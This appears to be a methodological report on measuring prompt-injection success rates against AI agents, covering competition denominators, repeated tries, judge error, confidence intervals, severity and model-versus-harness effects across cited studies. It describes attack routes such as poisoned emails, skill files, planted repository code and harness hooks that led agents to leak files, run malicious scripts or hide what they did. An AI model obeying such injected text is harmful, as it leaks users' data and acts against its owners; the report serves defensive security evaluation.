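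Requiring concealment lowers the ASR by different amounts for different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also satisfied the response judge in about 53% of those, which gives its reported ASR of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied the judge in only 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so its ASR of 0.5% implies it took that action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's ASR is about 17 times Claude's if success requires concealment, but only about eight times if it doesn't. B's owner might prefer the measure that doesn't require concealment, since a leaked file is harmful even if B admits to sending it.

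#### Four rates from one competition

Participants could try an attack, read the response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. This produced two possible denominators, and the share of scenarios broken provides a third:

| What the rate describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on all models | 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts | 3.2% |
| Attacks submitted for judging | 8,648 successes in 67,634 submissions | 12.8% |
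| Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 | Successes in about 12,000 attempts | 0.5% |
| Scenarios in which someone broke Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 of 37 scenarios | 35% |

All four figures are correct. The 12.8% is the least useful for judging an agent because it depends partly on how well participants could recognise a promising response. The 0.5% is the success rate of an average attempt in the competition. The 35% measures what a crowd can do with an average of more than 300 attempts per scenario, so it is more relevant to an owner whose attackers are patient. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios.

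The choice of denominator can produce even more striking headline figures. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes an earlier Gray Swan competition that had a "100%" attack success rate but only one violation for every 25 chats, or 4%.

The organisers also found that successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so the ASR per attempt would probably have been similar in a competition half as long. But the share of scenarios broken can only grow as people keep trying, so it means little without the number of attempts.

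#### Results by type of agent

| Type of agent | ASR per attempt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uses specialised tools | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Operates a computer | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

These figures don't show that coding agents like A are safer than email assistants like B. The attacker goals differ between the three types, and nobody has matched them for difficulty. The paper suggests that its coding scenarios, which come from real coding sessions, may be more like the models' safety training data. The order also varies by model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher ASR when operating a computer (1.1%) than when using specialised tools (0.6%).

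#### Replaying the successful attacks

After the competition, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on every model that could handle the scenario. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On other weak models, they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time.

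The paper suggests that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That is plausible, but participants could also have adapted attacks that worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. With only 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, a few skilled people could have had a large influence. Still, the asymmetry is large enough that it is probably real. A tester who wants one fixed set of attacks for several coding agents should therefore collect attacks that worked on the most robust agent, because those that worked on a weak agent may not distinguish between the better ones.

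The replay also changed the models' ASRs. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 8.5% to 45%, because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model. Gemini was clearly the weakest model in the competition, but Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse in the replay. Replay and competition ASRs estimate different quantities, so they don't belong in one ranking.

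#### Uneven effort and other limits

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and everyone could choose which models and scenarios to attack. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order to reduce favouritism. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 participants, and the number of participants had no clear relationship to the ASR. The paper therefore attributes the ranking to the models themselves. That explanation is convincing for a gap as large as the one between 0.5% and 8.5%, but less so for the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%).

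The paper warns against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use. Participants knew more than most real attackers would, and the organisers asked for vendors' extra filters to be switched off. But participants had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack gradually. Each attack also ran only once per model, and many failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally broken.

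The 0.5% success rate applies to texts that motivated participants wrote as attacks, with full knowledge of the conversation. In Gray Swan's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) argues that even 0.5% is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But most of the emails B reads are not attacks, so multiplying 0.5% by the number of emails would greatly exaggerate the risk. To estimate how often B will be hijacked, its owner would also need to know how many attacks it receives and how good they are.

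#### Newer models

Some models released since the competition are much more robust. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* identifies the benchmark as Gray Swan's. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

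The same benchmark ranked the three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order to OpenAI's own tests, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports:

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

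The two results could both be right, because the tests used different attacks and counted tries differently. A buyer has to decide which test better matches the attackers they expect. The small differences in OpenAI's column may also be due to chance. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Luna's 2.94% from OpenAI's tests would make the two models look similar, but on the shared benchmark Luna's rate is about 22 times as high.

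### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, which is a smaller rise than the formula predicts. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, and the average success rate after 25 tries would be almost 100%.

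The attacker goals must therefore have differed a great deal. Suppose five attacks had success rates of 95%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 0% on a single try (invented numbers). Their average is 57%. After 25 tries, the first four would almost certainly have succeeded at least once and the fifth never would, so the average would be about 80%. An owner would want to know the rate for each attack, which the 57% average doesn't show.

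The same thing happens whenever scenarios differ. Putting the average p into the formula gives a higher answer than applying the formula to each scenario and then averaging. Published results for newer models show the difference:

| Model and test | One try | Number of tries | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
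| Claude Opus 4.5, a different Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The first two rows come from Schneier on Security, the next two from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last from VentureBeat. The prediction for Opus 5 is rough because 0.2% is a rounded figure. The reported rate is below the prediction in every row, most clearly with many tries. Some scenarios probably resist almost any number of attempts. Repeated tries may also not be fully independent, for example if an attacker keeps using similar texts.

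An attacker who learns from failures could succeed more often than the formula predicts, since p would rise with each try. Measuring success after k tries directly is therefore safer than calculating it from one try. If only single-try data are available, the tester should at least estimate p separately for each scenario.

The right k depends on how many attempts an attacker can make against the agent. A stranger can easily send B many emails. An attacker who has put text in a file in A's repository gets another try every time the developer asks A to read that file. The shop may limit attempts against C by blocking a customer whose order notes keep causing trouble.

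The average success rate for one try is the right figure when an attacker tries once against each of many targets. If an attacker sends one email to each of 1,000 companies whose assistants work like B, and the average success rate is 0.5%, the expected number of successes is five. This holds even if some of the companies are almost immune, because the expected total is the sum of the companies' individual probabilities. The owner of a single agent under sustained attack needs the success rate for repeated tries.

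### Correcting for judge error

An oracle that is right most of the time can still give a badly wrong ASR, particularly when successes are rare. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it detects, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it correctly scores as failures. If p is the true success rate, the expected observed rate q is:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

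Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show how judge error distorts ASRs. Solving it for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the true ASR is 5.9%. In 1,000 runs, the judge detects 53 of the 59 real successes and wrongly counts 47 of the 941 failures as successes. The reported ASR is therefore 10%, and nearly half of the 100 reported successes are false. With a specificity of 0.99, the judge would add only nine false successes, and the reported ASR would be about 6.2%.

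Specificity matters so much because failed attacks far outnumber successful ones. For an agent as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena, a judge that misread one failure in 200 as a success could produce an ASR of 0.5% even if no attack had succeeded. The Arena's tool judge makes this less likely because it looks for a specific action.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If a tester checks 100 failed attacks by hand and finds that the judge scored five as successes, the judge's true error rate on failed attacks could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. With a reported ASR of 10% and a sensitivity of 0.90, the corrected ASR could then be from zero to about 9%. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because the tester has to find real successes among the many runs that the judge scored as failures.

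Judge error can also create or reverse a difference between agents. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Its errors are mostly failed attacks counted as successes on one system and successful attacks counted as failures on the other, so the reported ASRs are 60% and 46%. They also cite a jailbreaking study in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a model judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

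This is a particular risk for A, B and C. A judge that reads A's full log will catch successes that it would miss in C's replies. The tester should therefore estimate the judge's errors separately for each agent, because applying a single correction to all three could make the comparison worse.

Judges disagree most about partial success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) scored 14,560 runs of one agent with two judges. One judge rated 5.6% of runs as full success and 2.0% as partial compliance, while the other rated 5.3% and 7.3%. Counting both categories as successes would give an ASR of 7.6% with the first judge and 12.6% with the second. The similar rates of full success are reassuring, but the judges may have picked different runs.

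### Confidence intervals and clustered runs

Even with a perfect oracle, the measured ASR varies by chance. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a study of defences for tool-using agents, reports its rates with Wilson intervals, which still work when there are few or no successes. If an agent never sends the canary in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). Zero successes in 20 runs is therefore compatible with an ASR of up to 16%, and the tester would need about 380 runs without a success to bring the upper end down to 1%.

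Comparisons need even more runs. In an invented example, the canary arrives in 10 of B's 100 runs and 5 of A's 100. B's ASR is twice as high, but the 95% interval for the difference, calculated by a related method that the same study uses, runs from about −3 to +13 percentage points, so the tester can't rule out that A is the worse of the two.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which they usually aren't. Suppose a tester runs 20 scenarios ten times each and B sends the canary in 40 of the 200 runs. If the scenarios are very different, B may have sent it every time in four scenarios and never in the other 16. The tester then has results for 20 scenarios and has learned hardly anything more from the repeats.

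A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent runs as the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios and 1 if they always agree. With ten runs per scenario and ρ = 0.5, 200 runs carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The margin of error for an ASR of 20% then grows from about 5.5 to about 13 percentage points.

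The bootstrap handles this without an estimate of ρ. The tester repeatedly draws a random sample of the results, with replacement, and calculates the ASR each time. The spread of these ASRs gives the interval. The choice of what to draw is important. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, draws whole test cases, which keeps the related queries in each case together. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) draws both attacker goals and user contexts, because results that share either can be alike.

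For B, 20 user tasks and five attacker goals make 100 scenarios, but an estimate of how well B would resist a new goal is based on only five examples. Drawing individual runs would hide this. Adding goals would improve the estimate much more than adding repeats.

The Arena's intervals by type of agent are about as narrow as they would be if all the attempts were independent. But 50 people made most of the attempts, and one person's attempts are often variations on the same idea, so the real uncertainty is almost certainly larger. The paper recommends running each attack several times and using a bootstrap in future.

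### Severity of harm

An ASR counts every success equally. CAISI's average of 57% covers five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand.

CAISI looked at each goal separately. Stealing large amounts of data had a low success rate but would be so harmful that it still deserved attention. Running a malicious script was worse, because it succeeded often and could enable many other attacks. An owner who saw only the average success rate might spend time preventing the harmless email instead.

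*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports severity alongside the ASR. It rates each unauthorised action from 0 to 10, takes the worst action in each run and averages these scores across runs. It also reports the share of runs that score at least 8. This share is needed because an average of 1 could mean trivial harm in every run, or the maximum harm in one run out of ten and none in the rest.

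Severity scores depend on who assigns them. For B, forwarding a newsletter and forwarding a contract could be the same tool call with very different consequences. The tester can avoid some disputes over severity by publishing the success rate for each goal and letting owners apply their own weights.

### Utility under attack

AgentDojo, the ETH Zurich framework that CAISI used, reports utility alongside the ASR, so an agent can't score well by doing nothing. It scores the user task and the attacker goal separately because an agent can complete both, one or neither.

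Three invented versions of B show why both scores are necessary. Each faces 100 attacks:

| Version of B | Task done, no canary | Task done, canary sent | Task failed, no canary | Task failed, canary sent | ASR | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20% | 85% |
| With a list of allowed recipients | 84 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0% | 84% |
| Stops at any suspicious email | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0% | 30% |

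The last two versions can't be told apart by ASR alone, but few people would keep using the last one. The version as first built looks best on utility alone, but it leaks in one run out of five.

Utility under attack also needs a baseline. If the second version completes 86 of the same 100 tasks when no attack is present, the attacks disrupt very little of its work. If it completes all 100, they disrupt 16%, which may matter to an attacker who only wants to cause trouble. Defences can also disrupt work by blocking legitimate actions, and *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* measures how often they do.

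An AgentDojo result also depends on the version of the benchmark. CAISI, for example, fixed bugs in the default scenarios and added attacker goals for running untrusted programs, stealing data in bulk and automated phishing. AgentDojo normally tries each attack once, so its ASRs aren't comparable with ASRs measured over 15 or 25 tries.

### What a reported ASR has to state

To interpret an ASR or compare it with another, a reader needs at least:

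- the system under test, including which protections were active
- the success criteria, including whether the agent must also hide the attack or complete the user task
- the oracle and its estimated error rates for each agent
- the attacker goals, where they came from and the success rate for each
- the attacker's access, knowledge and feedback, and whether the attacker practised on the same agent or scenarios
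- the number of successes and the denominator, including how the tester counted crashes, timeouts and runs in which the agent never read the attack
- the number of tries per scenario and how the tester combined them
- a confidence interval and the unit it treats as independent
- utility with and without the attack

A short report on B could read as follows, with invented numbers: "B, version 2.3 with no recipient list, sent the canary to an unauthorised address in 20 of 200 runs (10%; 95% interval 4% to 17%, from resampling scenarios). We ran 20 scenarios ten times each, using fixed emails written without access to B, and counted crashes as failed attacks. The attack succeeded at least once in seven scenarios. The mail server detected all 30 canaries we sent as a check and recorded none in 200 runs without an attack. B completed 84% of user tasks under attack and 88% without." A table of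 results for each attacker goal would complete the report.

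## Separating model effects from harness effects

An ASR shows how often attacks on an agent succeed, but not what its builder should change. Suppose B has an ASR of 20%, while a rival email assistant built on a different framework with a different model has an ASR of 6% in the same scenarios (invented numbers). B's builder could switch to the rival's model, its framework, or both. The comparison doesn't show which to choose, because the products differ in both model and harness, a problem statisticians call confounding. More runs would make both estimates more precise, but they wouldn't show which part causes the difference.

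### How a crossed design works

A crossed design runs every model in every harness. For B and its rival, this means testing two more combinations. The results could look like this (invented numbers):

| | B's model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| B's harness | 20% | 10% |
| Rival's harness | 16% | 6% |

Changing the model lowers the ASR by 10 points in either harness, and changing the harness lowers it by 4 points with either model. These average changes, called main effects, add up here, so the builder would gain more by renting the rival's model than by changing the harness.

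However, the original 20% and 6% are also compatible with quite different results for the two new combinations. Suppose the rival's model has an ASR of 19% in B's harness, and B's model has an ASR of 21% in the rival's harness. Switching from B's model to the rival's then lowers the ASR by 1 point in B's harness and by 15 in the rival's. The average, 8 points, is far from the effect in either harness. When the effect of one part depends on the other, the two interact. Here the interaction is 14 points, the difference between 15 and 1.

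Model and harness effects are likely to interact in agents. For example, B's attack success rate for the canary depends on the model when B has no list of allowed recipients, but is 0% with any model when it has one.

Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale. If a new model raises the ASR from 10% to 20% in one harness and from 30% to 60% in another, there is an interaction in percentage points, because the increases are 10 and 30 points, but not in ratios, because the ASR doubles in both. An interaction exists on any scale if the ranking changes, for example if the first harness is safer with one model and the second is safer with the other.

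Interactions take many runs to measure because the chance errors of all four combinations add up. With 100 independent runs per combination and ASRs near 20%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for a main effect and about 16 for the interaction.

### Two web agents with two models

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses its benchmark, StakeBench, to test two harnesses, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. NanoBrowser is a browser extension with separate modules for planning and navigation, while BrowserUse runs a single loop. The agents shop for a user in a simulated online store. The attacker can write only what a real reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product details.

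The indirect injection test combined 13 attack templates with 12 product categories and ran each case three times, for 468 runs per combination. The attack success rates, in percent:

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Change with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.67 | 68.59 | 55.13 | +26.92 |
| BrowserUse | 52.99 | 53.85 | 53.42 | +0.86 |
| Average | 47.33 | 61.22 | 54.27 | +13.89 |

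Which harness is safer depends on the model. NanoBrowser is about 11 points safer than BrowserUse with GPT-5, but about 15 points less safe with Gemini. These differences nearly cancel when averaged across models, so the two harness averages differ by less than 2 points and hide the harness's effect. The average model effect of 14 points is also misleading, because it is about half the effect in NanoBrowser and far more than the effect in BrowserUse.

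The interaction is 26 points. Its 95% interval would be about 17 to 35 points if the runs were independent, and about 11 to 41 if the three runs of each case always agreed. Both intervals exclude zero, so the interaction is probably real for these cases, though 13 templates are a small sample of possible attacks.

Part of the explanation may be that Gemini worked badly in BrowserUse. Wang and colleagues also recorded how often the user's task was seriously disrupted and how often the agent behaved erratically, for example by looping. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini in BrowserUse raised the rate of serious disruption from 19% to 45% and the rate of erratic behavior from 5% to 29%. In NanoBrowser, the increases were much smaller (23% to 37%, and 4% to 10%). Gemini may have been more susceptible to injected instructions in both harnesses, but in BrowserUse it may often have failed before it could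 carry them out.

Another experiment gives this explanation some support. In one type of purchasing attack on BrowserUse, starting the agent directly at the injected text instead of the shop's homepage raised the ASR from 70.8% to 97.2%. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to removing failures that happened before the agent reached the attack. They don't report this result by model, so it doesn't show that such failures were more common with Gemini. If they were, better support for Gemini in BrowserUse could make the agent more useful and easier to attack.

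When the attacker could change the user's request, which model was more vulnerable depended on the harness. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the attack success rate from 79.0% to 85.8% in NanoBrowser but lowered it from 92.3% to 76.9% in BrowserUse.

The harness effect also depended on the attacker's goal. When the attacker wanted the agent to buy a product from a different category than the user had asked for, the two harnesses had similar ASRs (30.6% for BrowserUse and 27.8% for NanoBrowser). When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the ASR was 5.6% for BrowserUse but still 27.8% for NanoBrowser.

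GPT-5 also judged whether attacks succeeded, and it matched human labels 90.7% of the time. That isn't accurate enough for a 0.86-point difference to be meaningful. Judge errors could produce a 26-point interaction only if they were very uneven across the four combinations. Both models are more than a year old and the study covers one shop, so the exact figures may not apply to current web agents. But the study shows that a model's result in one harness can predict its result in another poorly.

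### One model in several harnesses

Some studies keep the model the same and change only the harness. This measures the harness effect for that model, but it can't show whether the effect would be the same with another model.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, tested personal assistants that have access to a user's files, email and software tools. Their 120 scenarios place an attack in a skill file (instructions that the agent loads for certain kinds of work), in an email from a trusted sender or on a web page. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the open-source assistant OpenClaw, in a lighter alternative called Nanobot, and in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw with a sandbox and network limits. The attack success rates, in percent:

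| Harness for Sonnet 4.6 | Skill files | Email | Web pages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Nanobot | 50.0 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 48.6 |
| NemoClaw | 58.3 | 58.3 | 20.8 | 45.8 |

Skill files were the most dangerous surface in OpenClaw, while email was the most dangerous in Nanobot. Web pages were the least dangerous in all three harnesses.

This reversal rests on few cases. The OpenClaw figures are consistent with 40 cases per surface, but most of the figures for the other two harnesses aren't possible with 40. They are consistent with 24, so the researchers may have used a smaller set for those harnesses. If so, email had 15 successes in Nanobot and skill files had 12, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the overall 8.6-point difference between OpenClaw and Nanobot would run from about −6 to +23 points.

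Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the combination of model and framework. The results from StakeBench make that plausible, but their own experiment can't test it because they ran four models other than Sonnet 4.6 only in OpenClaw. ASRs in OpenClaw ranged from 40.0% for Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. That is a larger difference than the harness made for Sonnet, but nobody can tell from these data how GPT-5.1 would do in Nanobot.

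They present their result as an extension of *Safety under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which they say had already found that the harness changes measured safety. They say the earlier study measured only proxies for safety, and that their work adds evidence about harmful actions.

*Beyond the Payload* has stronger evidence of a harness effect. It tested GPT-5.4 in two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode, on 20 real repositories. The researchers planted code in a configuration or test file. The code would send data to a mock server if the agent ran it, and an attack counted as successful if the data arrived. A model judge also measured the alert rate, which is how often the agent warned the user about the planted code or refused to run it.

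When the user asked for environment setup in plain words, the ASR was 31.0% in Codex and 17.1% in OpenCode, with alert rates of 33.3% and 20.0%. When the user asked the agent to run the tests, the ASR was 51.3% in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode, with alert rates of 10.3% and 2.9%. Each figure comes from about 35 to 42 runs.

The study also repeated each task with three other wordings. The results for all four wordings together, with about 145 to 160 runs per agent and task, are more precise. In percent:

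| Agent and model | Setup: ASR | Setup: alerts | Tests: ASR | Tests: alerts | ASR over all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 29.6 | 30.9 | 44.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.8 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 10.6 | 23.0 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 21.8 | 13.1 | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6 | 20.1 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 6.6 |

The last column also includes fixing a bug and adding a feature. Replacing Codex with OpenCode cut the overall ASR by about 15 points, while replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in Codex changed it by less than half a point. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are successive models from one company, so this comparison doesn't show that harnesses generally matter more than models. The researchers didn't run GPT-5.5 in OpenCode, so it's unknown whether the harness's effect depends on the model.

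OpenCode may have had a lower ASR simply because it ran less of the repository's code. It probably wasn't better at spotting the attack, since its alert rate was lower too. One table lists a task success rate of 20.6% for OpenCode and 36.8% for Codex, which fits this explanation. However, another table lists 64.3% for Codex in the same setting, so the task success figures are unreliable. Claude Code's reported task success is zero in 610 runs. Unless that is a scoring error, its low ASR is weak evidence that it is secure.

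The study gave every agent permission to act without asking, so the gap between Codex and OpenCode could differ with approval prompts switched on.

#### The user's wording

The user's wording can also affect a comparison between harnesses. In 1,917 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with plain requests, 21.1% with chatty ones, 20.5% with very short ones and 26.5% with ones full of typing errors. After adjustment for the task and the agent's instructions, very short requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29% (95% interval 2% to 49%). The other two wordings had no clear effect. All these runs used the same 20 repositories, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests.

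The paper gives two opposite explanations for the effect of very short requests. The first is that the agent explores more and so discovers the planted code, and the second is that it does less and never reaches the code. The second explanation fits the data better, since the agent read the planted file about as often with short requests as with plain ones and raised slightly fewer alerts. In one example, a plain request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, while a short one led to 37 tool calls and two test commands.

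The choice of task mattered much more than the wording. The attack success rate was about five times as high for running tests as for fixing a bug.

### Comparing two finished products

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, include a comparison that can't separate the model from the harness. They tested two coding agents on 30 ordinary indirect injection cases, each with a model from its own vendor:

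| Product and model | ASR | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 36.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is more secure but much less useful. The difference in attack success rate (ASR) comes from only seven successes versus five, and its 95% interval of about −13 to +27 points includes zero. The difference in utility is better established, with an interval of about 10 to 57 points.

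Even with thousands of cases, these figures couldn't show whether GPT-5.4 is easier to hijack than Sonnet 4.5 or whether Codex protects its model less well than Claude Code. Claude Code's lower utility also suggests that it may sometimes have avoided the attack because it didn't get far enough into the task.

The same paper's main experiment allows a rough check. It tests whether outside content can get an agent to save a malicious instruction in its own instruction file or install a malicious skill. The two coding agents took part in these tests, and so did five other harnesses that ran both models. The ASRs for the two surfaces combined, with 60 cases per figure, in percent:

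| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0 | 46.7 |
| Nanobot | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| NemoClaw | 26.7 | 38.3 |
| SeClaw | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| ZeroClaw | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Codex | 65.0 | not tested |
| Claude Code | not tested | 26.7 |

In the five shared harnesses, the ASR with GPT-5.4 ranged from 12 points below to 8 points above the ASR with Sonnet 4.5, but the gap between Codex and Claude Code is 38 points. The models alone probably can't explain a gap that large, so most of it seems to come from the harnesses or from how well each vendor has fitted its model to its own harness. This assumes that the two models would compare in Codex and Claude Code much as they do in the shared harnesses, which could be wrong if model and harness interact. The 30 ordinary injection cases can't be checked this way because only the two coding agents ran them.

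#### A larger crossed design

Four of the harnesses in *AutoRedClaw* ran with all four of its models on these attacks, with 150 cases per combination. The ASRs, in percent:

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 64.7 | 62.0 | 54.7 | 81.3 |
| Nanobot | 52.7 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| SeClaw | 9.3 | 6.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| ZeroClaw | 11.3 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 63.3 |

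Analysis of variance divides the variation in such a table into shares. Here the harness accounts for about 76% of the variation, the model for 16%, and interaction and chance for the remaining 8%. For StakeBench, the shares are about 1% for the harness, 53% for the model, and 46% for interaction and chance.

The shares in both results depend on what the researchers chose to include, so neither result applies to agents in general. SeClaw and ZeroClaw are built for security. If the table contained only OpenClaw and Nanobot, the harness would account for less than 1%.

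The averages again obscure important differences between combinations of model and harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest ASR of the four models in OpenClaw but the second highest in Nanobot. In ZeroClaw, the ASR was below 19% with three of the models but 63.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone who chose ZeroClaw for its results with GPT-5.4 and then switched to DeepSeek to save money could lose most of the protection.

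Part of DeepSeek's high ASR comes from how Li and colleagues selected the cases. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro to write the attacks and try them out in OpenClaw, and kept only the cases where the attack succeeded. This inflates DeepSeek's ASR relative to the other models and probably OpenClaw's relative to the other harnesses. A fairer crossed design would select attacks without running them on any system in the comparison, or select equal numbers by testing on each system.

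### Attacks that bypass the model

Some attacks succeed without the model making any decision about them. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack through commands that a harness runs automatically when certain events occur. The tests covered 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five models, with 1,000 runs in total. The attack succeeded in 77.0% of runs, and in 92.5% of runs on the most vulnerable harness. It worked at least sometimes on every harness, and no model explicitly blocked it in any run.

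The choice of model can affect whether the triggering event occurs, but once it does, the harness runs the command without querying the model. Better training against prompt injection can't stop that step, so the fix has to be in the harness.

A weaker form of the same problem appears in *Beyond the Payload*. Its figures for Codex imply that in about 12 of the 71 successful attacks on the test-running task, the test suite ran the code in the planted file without the agent ever having read it. The same is true of about 11 of the 48 successful attacks on environment setup. A model that recognised all the malicious code it read would still have failed to stop these attacks, but a sandbox without network access would have stopped them.

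### Whether agents can be ranked

A single ranking of all agents isn't meaningful on this evidence, because NanoBrowser ranks above BrowserUse with GPT-5 but below it with Gemini. Even with the model and harness fixed, the order can depend on the setting, as the Arena's rates for different types of agent showed.

Rankings can still be useful for particular configurations and scenarios. In OpenClaw, Wei and colleagues found the same ranking of five models for skill files, email and web pages. With GPT-5.4, OpenCode had a lower ASR than Codex on all four coding tasks. In *AutoRedClaw*, SeClaw had a much lower ASR than OpenClaw with all four models. A ranking that holds under many conditions is unlikely to be due to the chance choice of one scenario.

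Even then, the safest agent may not be the best choice. In those tests, SeClaw completed 53% of user tasks on average, compared with 79% for OpenClaw. A company that can't accept that loss has to compare the remaining agents, whose ranking may be much less clear.

#### The buyer's case for testing whole products

Someone who buys A gets its model and harness together and doesn't need to know which of them stopped an attack. A test of the whole product includes everything the buyer will use, such as the vendor's prompts, approval settings and filters. Wang and colleagues also argue that testers should measure prompt injection risk on complete systems.

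A crossed design can mislead a buyer because it may include combinations that nobody sells, or a model in a harness whose vendor never tuned it for that model. If vendor A's harness scores badly on average because it works poorly with two other vendors' models, that average doesn't matter to a buyer who will only use the harness with A's own model.

However, a product test has to resemble the buyer's situation. A ranking based on coding agents that act without approval doesn't help a company that requires approval for every network request. A buyer also can't assume that an old result still applies after the vendor changes the model. In the studies above, a new model changed the overall ASR by less than half a point in Codex and by 27 points in NanoBrowser.

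#### The researcher's case for crossed designs

Researchers usually want to explain a result or predict the next one. If an agent becomes safer after an update that changed both its model and its harness, a product test can't show which change to keep. A study that tests a new defence in only one harness can't show whether the defence will work in others.

Crossed designs get expensive quickly. Testing five models in five harnesses, with 20 scenarios run ten times each, takes 5,000 runs. Leaving out some combinations saves money, but the researcher has to assume the missing ones follow the same pattern as the rest, which would have been wrong for ZeroClaw with DeepSeek.

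Some combinations of model and harness aren't available to testers. Li and colleagues couldn't run Gemini in NemoClaw because of a software conflict, and they tested the coding agents only with the models those products support natively. C's supplier doesn't disclose its model, so nobody outside the company can run that model in another harness.

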